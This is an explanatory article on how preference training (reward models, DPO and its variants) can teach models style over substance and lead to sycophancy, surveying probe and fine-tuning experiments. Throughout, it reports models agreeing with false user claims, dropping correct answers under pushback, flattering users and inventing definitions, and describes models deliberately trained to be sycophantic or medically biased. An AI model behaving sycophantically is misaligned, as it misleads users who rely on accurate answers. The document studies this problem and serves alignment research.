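# How preference training learns style, and how style can lead to sycophancy

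## Preference pairs, reward models, style and sycophancy

Preference training is a stage of language model development in which developers use comparisons to adjust the model's answers. A person or another AI model marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers collect thousands of these judgements and train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous when ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022. In RLHF, developers first train a reward model, a second network that scores each answer, and then train the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model.

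A comparison records which answer won but not why. The winner may have been more accurate, but it may also have been longer, better formatted, friendlier or more confident, and training can reinforce any of these differences that appears often enough among the winners. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) links this kind of learning to two known faults of current models, sycophancy and a bias toward long answers. Sycophancy means endorsing or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Training that rewards friendliness need not make a model sycophantic, because a friendly answer can still correct a user's mistake.

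### How developers collect preference pairs

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one chosen and one rejected. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual ways to collect these pairs. In an early interface from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a worker chatted with a model and chose between two replies. Companies also ask their own users to choose between answers. ChatGPT has shown people two answers side by side, and Arena, a public website for comparing models, does the same and adds a button for a tie.

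Many interfaces also let raters record how strong their preference is. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". An eight-point scale has no middle, so the rater has to pick a side. Much of this detail disappears before training. Anthropic's early work, for example, used the eight-point scale but reduced each judgement to a binary label. The label is then the same whether the rater found the chosen answer slightly nicer or found the other one false. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to beat the alternative shown, and both can be wrong.

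Some preference pairs are built from ratings of single answers. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI judgements, pairs the highest-rated answer to each prompt with a randomly drawn lower-rated one. For mathematics problems, developers can create pairs without a judge by using a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer.

AI judges are popular mainly because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. Anthropic's constitutional AI is the earliest documented large-scale use of AI judges. The developers give a feedback model the prompt, some written principles and two answers labelled A and B, and ask which answer is better according to the principles. Early versions compared the probabilities that the feedback model assigned to "A"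 and "B"; now the judge more often writes out its reasoning before it picks.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Random errors tend to cancel over many pairs, but an AI judge that consistently prefers bulleted lists will repeat that preference in every batch. However, "low bias" understates the bias in human data. Lambert's own list of problems in preference data includes favouring long answers, certain formats and particular opening words, as well as raters' preference for agreement. He also mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies, since the writer may favour a reply that sides with them.

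### Style and substance

The substance of an answer is its claims, recommendations and reasons. Its style is how it presents them, including length, formatting, tone and expressed confidence. Two answers with the same substance but different styles form a style pair.

A small example shows the difference. A user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks a model to confirm it. The capital is Canberra. Four answers are possible:

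| | Plain | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| **Correction** | No, the capital is Canberra. | Thanks for asking, I'm happy to help! No, the capital is Canberra. |
| **Agreement** | Yes, the capital is Sydney. | Thanks for asking, I'm happy to help! Yes, the capital is Sydney. |

The two answers in each row are a style pair, since the warm version only adds a friendly opening. The two answers in each column differ only in substance. The answers on each diagonal differ in both, and the diagonal most relevant to sycophancy compares the plain correction with the warm agreement. If a rater prefers the warm agreement, or a reward model scores it higher, the pleasant tone has counted for more than the false statement.

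Style and content are rarely easy to separate in real answers. Lambert illustrates style with two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply is to practise the slides a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm reply first calls the worry a normal reaction, then suggests doing one quick run-through, picking one or two main points, and resting. The warm reply is kinder but also gives different advice, so a rater who chose it might have done so for either reason.

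Style can also be part of what makes an answer good. A frightened person may take in advice better with some reassurance, and a beginner may need every step of a long explanation. Lambert argues that style is closely tied to information, and that people who dismiss preference training as "just style" miss much of its value. He notes that average users on Arena often prefer longer, more complete answers to terse ones, partly because length can look like thoroughness to someone who judges quickly. But he attributes the high Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 chat models to a more succinct and clever style, so raters evidently do not always reward length.

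Researchers therefore need a way to decide when a preference for some feature is a mistake. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes the problem as rewarding attributes that predict the labels without tracking the quality of the answer, usually called spurious features. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) give a stricter test: a feature is spurious if changing it, while holding the prompt and all other features fixed, does not change the expected true reward. Length is often hard to classify because a longer answer may contain both more useful material and more padding. Lamparth and colleagues accept that their test can therefore class length as relevant.

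The same difficulty affects ties. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* defines a tie as two actions with equal true value. A style pair is therefore a tie only when the difference in style doesn't matter to the user. It is reasonable to assume this for the question about Australia's capital, but perhaps not for the nervous speaker.

### Agreement, flattery and emotional validation

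In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters powerful people to gain something from them. Nearly all the dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) mention flattery or praise, and several mention the advantage the flatterer hopes for. A language model has no such personal gain to seek, so Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, treat AI sycophancy as a product of training data, training objectives and design choices. Researchers define it by the content of the answers, without making claims about motives.

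The narrowest definition of sycophancy concerns agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) start from prompts in which the user states or implies something false. They score each answer from 0 to 1 for how strongly it endorses the user's position, and define a model's sycophancy as its average score over such prompts. Their definition excludes mistakes the model would make even if the user had expressed no view. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) tests for this by counting agreement as sycophantic only when the model correctly answers a neutral version of the question. For example, agreeing with a user who thinks Sydney is Australia's capital is sycophantic if the model answers "Canberra" when asked neutrally, but is ignorance if it answers "Sydney" then too.

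Du and colleagues use the same claim about Sydney to illustrate informational sycophancy, which is agreement with a claim that the facts refute. Cognitive sycophancy is the uncritical endorsement of an interpretation or judgement, such as agreeing with a student that one failed exam has probably ruined their future. Their third type, affective sycophancy, concerns emotions, as when a model tells a user who is furious with a colleague that anyone would be just as angry. The last two types are much harder to measure than the first, because identifying them requires a view about what a sensible friend would have said, whereas informational sycophancy can be checked against a reference source.

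*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes praise from agreement. Agreement is about whether the model adopts the user's position, and praise is about how positively it evaluates the position or the person. An answer can do one without the other. For example, "You clearly know your geography, but the capital is Canberra" praises the user while correcting them, and "Yes, the capital is Sydney" agrees without praise. *Sycophantic Praise* also separates open praise from social sycophancy, in which the affirmation is implicit, for instance when a model validates a feeling or accepts the user's framing without comment.

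Warmth alone doesn't fit any of these kinds. The warm correction in the table thanks the user and contradicts them, but isn't sycophantic. The warm agreement is sycophantic because of the word "yes", and the plain agreement is just as false. An evaluation that counted friendly phrases would misjudge two of the four answers by flagging the warm correction and passing the plain agreement.

### From comparisons to a score

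To build a reward model, developers usually start from an existing language model and attach a small linear layer to it. The layer converts the network's internal state at the last token of the answer (a token is a word or piece of a word) into a single number, the score. Developers then train the model to give higher scores to the answers that raters preferred.

The standard link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that the chance of its winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $e^{r(x,y)}$, where $r$ is the score, then the probability that a rater prefers the chosen answer $y^+$ to the rejected answer $y^-$ is

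$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores predict that raters prefer each answer half the time. A score difference of 1 predicts that they prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, a difference of 2 predicts 88%, and a difference of 3 predicts 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair with score difference $\Delta = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$, the loss to minimise is

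$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta).$$

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 1.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point lower. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference $\Delta$ has size $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, which is 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73 in these cases. Pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly therefore change it most, and pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly change it.

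The formula rests on strong assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are transitive, one number captures them, only the difference between scores matters, and the pairs are independent, with no effects of individual raters. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. If some raters enjoy a chatty answer and others find it tiresome, a single score cannot represent both groups, so the reward model learns something like the average of their preferences.

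Because the prediction depends only on the difference between two scores, scores of 10 and 9 give the first answer the same 73% chance of being preferred as scores of −4 and −5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of how good an answer is. A score of 5 is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt. Likewise, anything that the two answers share drops out of the comparison. Comparing a warm correction with a warm agreement gives no direct information about the value of warmth, while comparing a warm correction with a plain one gives information almost only about warmth.

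### The score as a weighted sum

The linear layer at the end of a reward model gives the score a simple form. Let $\phi(x,y)$ be the list of numbers, or features, that the rest of the network computes from the prompt and the answer. The score multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot \phi(x,y) = w_1\phi_1(x,y) + w_2\phi_2(x,y) + \dots$$

Any constant term cancels within a pair, so the score difference becomes

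$$\Delta = w \cdot \big(\phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-)\big).$$

One can picture each answer as a point in a space with one axis per feature, and the weights $w$ as an arrow in that space. The further an answer lies in the direction of the arrow, the higher its score. The learned preference is this direction. Each training pair shifts the arrow by an amount proportional to

$$\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\big(\phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-)\big),$$

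that is, toward whatever the chosen answer had more of and away from whatever the rejected answer had more of. The calculation treats accuracy and exclamation marks alike. If chosen answers in a dataset are mostly longer than rejected ones, and nothing else in the data offsets this, the arrow tilts toward length.

The picture is exact for the last layer, but training usually changes the earlier layers too, so the features themselves change. The numbers inside a network are also not labelled "length" or "warmth". Lamparth and colleagues deal with the lack of labels by choosing features that people can interpret and computing the weighted sum of them that comes closest to the reward model's scores. The coefficients measure how heavily the scores rely on each feature, and a remainder covers whatever the chosen features leave out. The coefficients also depend on the set of answers used, because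 a reward model may rely heavily on length in one set and much less in another.

### Why many rewards fit the same comparisons

Since only differences between scores matter, adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the constant can differ from one prompt to the next. This is harmless as long as nobody compares scores across prompts.

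A more serious freedom concerns features that occur together. Suppose that a reward model has two features for the question about Australia, one that equals 1 when the answer is correct and one that equals 1 when it is warm. Suppose also that in every training pair the warm correction beats the plain agreement, with raters choosing it 88% of the time. The chosen answer is ahead by 1 on both features, so the score difference is the sum of the two weights, and any weights that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly:

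| Weight on correctness | Weight on warmth | Warm correction beats plain agreement | Plain correction beats warm agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

The three reward models make identical predictions for the training pairs. Between the plain correction and the warm agreement, one reliably favours the correction, one gives each answer an even chance, and one usually favours the agreement, which is false. More pairs of the same kind would not distinguish the models, because each constrains the same sum of the two weights. Training that starts with both weights at zero raises them equally and produces the model in the middle row. Pairs that vary warmth and correctness separately would distinguish the models, and in this small example a few kinds of pair are enough.

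*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough annotated comparisons between embeddings (a model's numerical summaries of texts), the estimated reward converges to the true one up to an additive constant. As the table shows, this requires the right kinds of comparisons as well as a large number of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* states that the comparisons do not determine the reward outside the range of answers that the data cover. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that a spurious feature can then be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

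Experiments show that this happens in real networks. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 for each task and model size. One task used human judgements of a chatbot's helpfulness. On held-out pairs from that dataset, the 25 models of the largest size averaged 69.2% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so they were nearly interchangeable by the usual measure.

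The researchers next had the reward models do best-of-N selection, in which a language model drafts N answers and the reward model keeps the one it scores highest. With 16 drafts, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners more than half of the time, both for helpfulness and for summaries of Reddit posts. Some of that disagreement may not matter, since several drafts can be about equally good. But reward models from other pretraining runs also gave the winners markedly lower scores than the model that had picked them, and the gap persisted at larger model sizes. The largest models had about three billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports a similar result with a newer base model, Google's Gemma 2B. Ten reward models trained on the same preference dataset gave scores that differed by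 more than an additive constant.

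## Direct preference optimisation and the pull of the reference model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that a language model's own probabilities can serve as reward scores, so DPO needs no separate reward model. DPO compares these probabilities with those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. Training discourages the new model from moving far from the reference model, which may be a problem if the reference model is sycophantic.

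### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the goal of RLHF. Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the same probability under the reference model. RLHF looks for the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

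The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when each answer has the same probability under both models, and grows as the new model favours answers that are unlikely under the reference model. Beta sets the weight of this penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training data, and without the penalty the language model may produce only a few high-scoring answers.

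Both terms are averages over the model's own answers, and the reward $r$ can be written as $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, so they combine into one:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The new denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values do not add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, turns it into one:

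$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals $-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best model's probabilities are therefore the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that they add up to 1.

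This formula is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. DPO gets around the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The term with $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it is one of the harmless constants that cancel when the Bradley-Terry formula compares two answers. What remains is the implicit reward, beta times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Putting it into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

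$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO drops the separate KL penalty. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the constraint enters implicitly, through the reference model. Training computes only log-ratios for the two answers in each pair, not the KL divergence itself.

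Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, the implicit reward can represent every reward the Bradley-Terry model allows, apart from the constant for each prompt. DPO is therefore as flexible as a separate reward model, and just as likely to reward warmth as if it were correctness when the two always occur together in the chosen answers.

### A worked update

In this example, beta is 0.1 and training has already made some progress on a pair. The log-ratio of the chosen answer is +2, so the model now gives it $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the probability that the reference model does. The log-ratio of the rejected answer is −1, so its probability is 0.37 times that under the reference model. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, and the margin is 0.3. Since $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$, the loss is 0.554. It was 0.693 at the start, when the two models were identical and every pair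 had a margin of zero.

Training changes the model's parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\text{margin})\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y^+\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\big).$$

The factor in front is 0.1 × 0.426, or about 0.043. As in reward-model training, it shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

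The update favours the chosen answer as a whole. If the warm correction about Canberra is chosen over the plain agreement, the update favours "Thanks for asking, I'm happy to help!" as well as "No, the capital is Canberra."

The loss does not require the chosen answer to become more likely. Log-ratios of −2 and −5 give the same margin of 0.3 as log-ratios of +2 and −1. In the first case, both answers have lost probability, which must have gone to answers outside the pair. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, ran into this problem when they trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to give biased answers to medical questions. In one set of runs, plain DPO produced the biased answer in only 17% of the target cases, and most responses contained no readable answer. Adding a term that directly rewards the probability of the chosen answer raised the rate of biased answers to 65%.

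### What beta does and does not limit

Beta determines how far the probabilities must move to express a given preference. If raters choose one answer 88% of the time, the implicit rewards must differ by 2. The log-ratios must differ by 20 if beta is 0.1, but by only 2 if beta is 1. A difference of 20 multiplies the odds between the two answers by almost 500 million, but over an answer of 200 tokens it amounts to an average change in log-probability of 0.1 per token.

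The calculation assumes that raters sometimes disagree. If every comparison of a given kind has the same winner, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it. Beta then affects how quickly the model moves but does not set a fixed limit on how far. Developers also limit the movement with methods such as stopping early or using a low learning rate.

The KL divergence also measures changes in style and substance in the same way. Suppose that the reference model gives each of the four answers about Australia's capital a probability of 25%, and that beta is 0.1. If warm answers earn 0.2 more reward than plain ones, the best model gives warm answers 88% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.33. If corrections instead earn 0.2 more than agreements, it gives corrections 88% of the time, with the same KL divergence. A larger beta would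 make both changes smaller, but it divides the whole reward, so the ratio of style weight to substance weight would stay the same.

How much a change costs depends on what the reference model already does. If it often opens with a friendly greeting, more greetings are cheap. If it nearly always agrees with users, corrections are expensive. The next table shows the effect when a correction earns 0.2 more reward than an agreement:

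| Corrections by the reference model | Best model, beta 0.2 | Best model, beta 0.1 | Best model, beta 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 86% |

With a beta of 0.1, a reward that makes a neutral model mostly honest still leaves the sycophantic model agreeing with false claims more than half the time. The penalty for moving away from the reference model limits the improvement from a good reward as well as the damage from a bad one.

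DPO has a related problem with pairs in which the reference model prefers the rejected answer. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, by Yuan, Yu and colleagues, calls this premature satisfaction. Suppose the reference model gives a sycophantic answer a log-probability 10 higher than an honest one, and training has reduced the gap to 4. The new model is still about 55 times as likely to give the sycophantic answer. But the gap has shrunk by 6, so with a beta of 0.1 the margin is +0.6, and the loss treats the pair as correctly ranked. The weight on the pair has dropped from 0.50 to 0.35, whereas it would be 0.60 if the loss compared the new model's two probabilities without the reference model. Training continues to reduce the gap, but the weight is too small for the error that remains.

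### The Qwen3-8B experiments

A sycophantic reference model can thus leave some sycophantic behaviour in place. In an informal series of blog posts, one author makes the stronger claim that the reference model also preserves sycophancy inside the trained model after its behaviour has improved. The author deliberately made Alibaba's Qwen3-8B sycophantic, then tried several ways of undoing it.

In the first post, *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*, the author fine-tuned the model on 3,236 examples of flattering agreement with false claims. When a user then suggested that the tube between the mouth and the stomach was the pharynx (it is the oesophagus), the model told them that they were absolutely right. To measure sycophancy, the author had a larger Qwen model judge more than 20,000 answers for agreement with false suggestions, abandonment of correct answers under challenge, and flattery.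 The overall sycophancy rate rose from 0.256 to 0.467.

The author next ran DPO on 3,074 pairs, each with an honest answer chosen and a sycophantic one rejected, using the sycophantic model as the reference. Sycophancy fell to 0.268, close to the original level. When asked "Are you sure?", the model gave up 26% of its correct answers, down from 60% and the same as before the sycophancy training. Recovery was weaker when users directly suggested a wrong answer, with a sycophancy rate of 0.447 compared with 0.393 for the original model.

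The author used a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer would be sycophantic. The probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Its score, the AUROC, is the probability that it ranks a randomly drawn sycophantic case above a randomly drawn honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on the sycophantic model's activations scored 0.815 on that model. Without retraining, it scored 0.677 on the DPO model and 0.611 on the base model, Qwen3-8B before any of this training.

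The author also fine-tuned both models on the sycophantic data again. After 5 training steps, the DPO model was more sensitive to users' wrong suggestions than the base model was after 50. The author concludes that DPO had suppressed sycophancy without removing it, and suggests that the reference model had acted like a rubber band, discouraging large internal changes.

The second post, *DPO Hides Sycophancy. SimPO Reorganizes It*, seemed to support this idea. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model. Training with SimPO on the same pairs reduced sycophancy to 0.176, and the old probe scored 0.503 on the resulting model, which is no better than guessing. But SimPO also divides an answer's log-probability by its length and requires a minimum margin, so the missing reference model was only one of several differences from DPO. The author acknowledged this and looked for a fairer test.

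That test was IPO, the subject of *Deeper Alignment Made a Worse Model*. IPO keeps the reference model and changes the shape of the loss. If $\rho$ is the log-ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\rho), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\rho - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

DPO's gradient fades as $\rho$ grows. IPO pushes $\rho$ toward a target value, which is 5 when beta is 0.1, and pushes harder the further $\rho$ is from it in either direction. If the sycophantic reference model preserved the internal pattern, the pattern should have survived IPO too, but the old probe scored 0.365, lower than for any other method. This deeper change did not improve the model. Sycophancy was 0.281, and accuracy on questions without pressure fell to 0.466, from 0.616 in the base model. The author dropped the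 rubber-band explanation and proposed that DPO changes the model less because its gradient fades once the pairs are well separated.

In the first DPO run, the margin between the implicit rewards reached 7.13. With a beta of 0.1, that is a difference of about 71 between the log-ratios, compared with 3 in the worked update. The new model had not stayed close to the reference model, at least on the training pairs, which also counts against the rubber band comparison.

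The later posts add two more methods with a pull toward a sycophantic reference model. *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace* covers GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from those that a reward model scores above the group's average. *My Best Alignment Fix Didn't Remove Sycophancy* covers DPO on better pairs. A 72-billion-parameter model revised the sycophantic model's answers according to written principles, and the author used the revisions as the chosen answers. The author also repeated some of the probe measurements:

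| Model | Sycophantic reference model | Sycophancy | Probe score, first report | Probe score, GRPO post | Probe score, revised-answers post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 0.256 | 0.611 | – | 0.661 |
| DPO | Yes | 0.268 | 0.677 | 0.784 | – |
| SimPO | No | 0.176 | 0.503 | 0.676 | – |
| IPO | Yes | 0.281 | 0.365 | 0.538 | – |
| GRPO | Yes | 0.169 | – | 0.665 | 0.651 |
| DPO on revised answers | Yes | 0.166 | – | – | 0.701 |

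The two least sycophantic models both had a sycophantic reference model. One of them was trained with DPO, which succeeded with better pairs where the first DPO run had failed. This is fairly good evidence that a sycophantic reference model does not prevent recovery, though it comes from one base model and one set of tests.

The probe scores are much less reliable. Three of them rose by 0.11 to 0.17 when the author repeated the measurements, which is more than the original difference of 0.07 between the DPO model and the base model. One finding about IPO also reversed. Removing the main sycophancy direction from the activations made no difference to a newly trained probe in the first analysis, but cut the probe's score from 0.982 to 0.372 in the second. The last set of measurements used a different sycophantic model, and the probe from that model scored 0.661 on the base model, well above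 the 0.523 that probes reached with random labels. Much of the signal therefore exists without any sycophancy training. The author had lost the original DPO model by then and could not repeat its comparison with the base model.

Each model's cases were labelled by that model's own answers, so the transferred probe's score of 0.677 on the DPO model means that it could partly distinguish the prompts on which this model still gave in from those on which it did not. The score does not show that sycophancy was hidden behind honest answers. The DPO model still had plenty of visible sycophancy. For example, it told a user that "hogline", a curling term, was an ice hockey term, and invented definitions to match. The probe might also be detecting which questions are hard.

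The relearning result is more direct, but it has a simple explanation. The DPO model was the sycophantic model plus a small set of added weights, so it probably needed less change than the base model to become sycophantic. Because the test compared only these two models, it can't show whether the reference model caused the difference between them.

### Detecting an error and agreeing anyway

Pandey (2026) ran a more careful experiment on anti-sycophancy training in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*. The experiment used DPO with a beta of 0.1 on two small chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT, with the original version of each model as its reference. The 1,000 preference pairs came from trivia questions. In half of them, the user suggested a wrong answer and the chosen reply corrected it. In the other half, the user was right and the chosen reply agreed, so a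 model could not do well by contradicting everyone. As a control, Pandey trained other copies of the models on the same prompts with randomly shuffled labels.

Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. Pandey then trained a linear probe to distinguish prompts in which the user was wrong from prompts in which the user was right, and tested whether it could also separate false statements from true ones:

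| Model | Before training | After anti-sycophancy DPO | After DPO with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

All the changes are smaller than 0.05, the limit Pandey set in advance for treating the scores as equivalent. The paper concludes that training against sycophancy "masks but does not remove" the circuit involved.

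However, this probe detects that the user is wrong, whether or not the model goes on to agree. A model needs that information to correct anyone, so the signal's survival is desirable and not a sign of leftover sycophancy. Pandey traces the signal to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. Switching these heads off in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% on another set of questions, while accuracy in judging facts hardly changed (69% before, 70% after). If DPO had erased the signal, it might well have made the model more sycophantic.

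The signal also persists when sycophancy gets worse. In Pandey's tests, Zephyr-7B, made from Mistral-7B with DPO, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as its predecessor, yet the same heads mattered to almost the same degree. Sycophancy fell from 39% in Llama 3.1 70B to 3.5% in Meta's update, Llama 3.3 70B, again with most of the same heads involved. Because the signal persisted while sycophancy rose in one model and fell in another, it can't be used to measure a model's underlying sycophancy.

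The experiment also provides little evidence about the reference model's effect, because Pandey did not vary the reference model or beta. Training adjusted only a small number of weights added to the attention layers, which may be enough to explain why the internal signal changed so little.

### A direct test of the KL penalty

Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether the pull toward a reference model explains why DPO changes models less than other training does. They trained each of their medical models to show one of three biases, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women regardless of the evidence. They used DPO for some models and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate target answers, for others. Among models that acquired the bias, the DPO versions kept more of their general medical accuracy, by an average of between 0.10 and 0.17 on a scale where 1 is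 the original model's accuracy.

Wang and colleagues suspected that DPO's implicit KL constraint was what preserved the model's existing knowledge, so they added an explicit KL penalty, with a weight of 0.1, to supervised fine-tuning. The penalty changed medical accuracy by +0.015, +0.002 and −0.009 for the three biases, while DPO's advantage in the same comparison was about 0.09 to 0.12. The penalty helped more training runs acquire two of the biases, but it did not preserve existing knowledge as well as DPO did.

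This evidence against a simple KL explanation is not strong. The uncertainty was large because only one to three configurations per bias had learned the behaviour well enough to enter the supervised comparison. The researchers also tried only one penalty weight, and their DPO runs included the extra term for the probability of the chosen answer. The experiment concerned useful knowledge in models with planted medical biases, and an old sycophantic habit might respond differently.

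### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful linear probe shows that a weighted sum of the activations carries information about the probe's labels, so what the result means depends on those labels. Pandey's labels recorded whether the user was wrong, while those in the Qwen series recorded whether the model was about to be sycophantic. Both kinds of probe can succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the label, such as the difficulty of the question or the wording of the prompt. Controls with random labels test whether a probe scores above chance but don't rule out such shortcuts.

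A failed transfer is also hard to interpret, because the old probe measures only one direction and training may have moved the information elsewhere or stored it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. This seems to have happened with IPO. In the repeated measurements, the old probe scored 0.538 on the IPO model, close to guessing, while a probe trained on that model's own activations averaged 0.931, the highest of the six models in *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*.

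A clearer internal signal of sycophancy does not necessarily mean a model is more sycophantic. *My Best Alignment Fix Didn't Remove Sycophancy* reports that the model trained with DPO on revised answers had the lowest sycophancy in the series, yet a new probe separated its sycophantic and honest cases better than those of the deliberately sycophantic model (0.877 against 0.853 at the best layer). The author interprets this to mean that training sharpened the distinction and taught the model to choose honesty.

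Finally, a probe cannot show that the model uses the information it finds. To show that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change, as Pandey did by switching off attention heads. A common method is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. The Qwen series repeatedly describes this as the missing experiment. Testing the role of the reference model would also require training several copies of the same sycophantic model on the same pairs with the same loss, varying only the reference model or beta.

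## Which stylistic features reward models score

Reward models give every answer a numerical score, which makes it easy for researchers to measure learned preferences about style. In recent measurements, lists and confident wording usually raise the score, and agreement with a mistaken user sometimes scores higher than the correct answer. The effect of length is less consistent. Several recent reward models give lower scores to long-winded solutions to mathematics problems, but longer answers to open-ended questions still tend to score higher.

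### Three ways to measure reliance on style

The simplest method is to measure a feature in many answers and correlate it with the score. Many features are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. But answers that differ in one feature usually differ in others too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset whose most negative texts also have more typos. On that dataset, a reward model that penalises only typos would appear to favour positive sentiment.

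Correlations can also mislead when they are calculated across answers to different prompts. If answers to prompts that call for long answers also tend to score highly, length and score will be correlated even if length makes no difference among answers to the same prompt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and found that the average size of the correlation was 0.32 across all prompts but only 0.10 within prompts.

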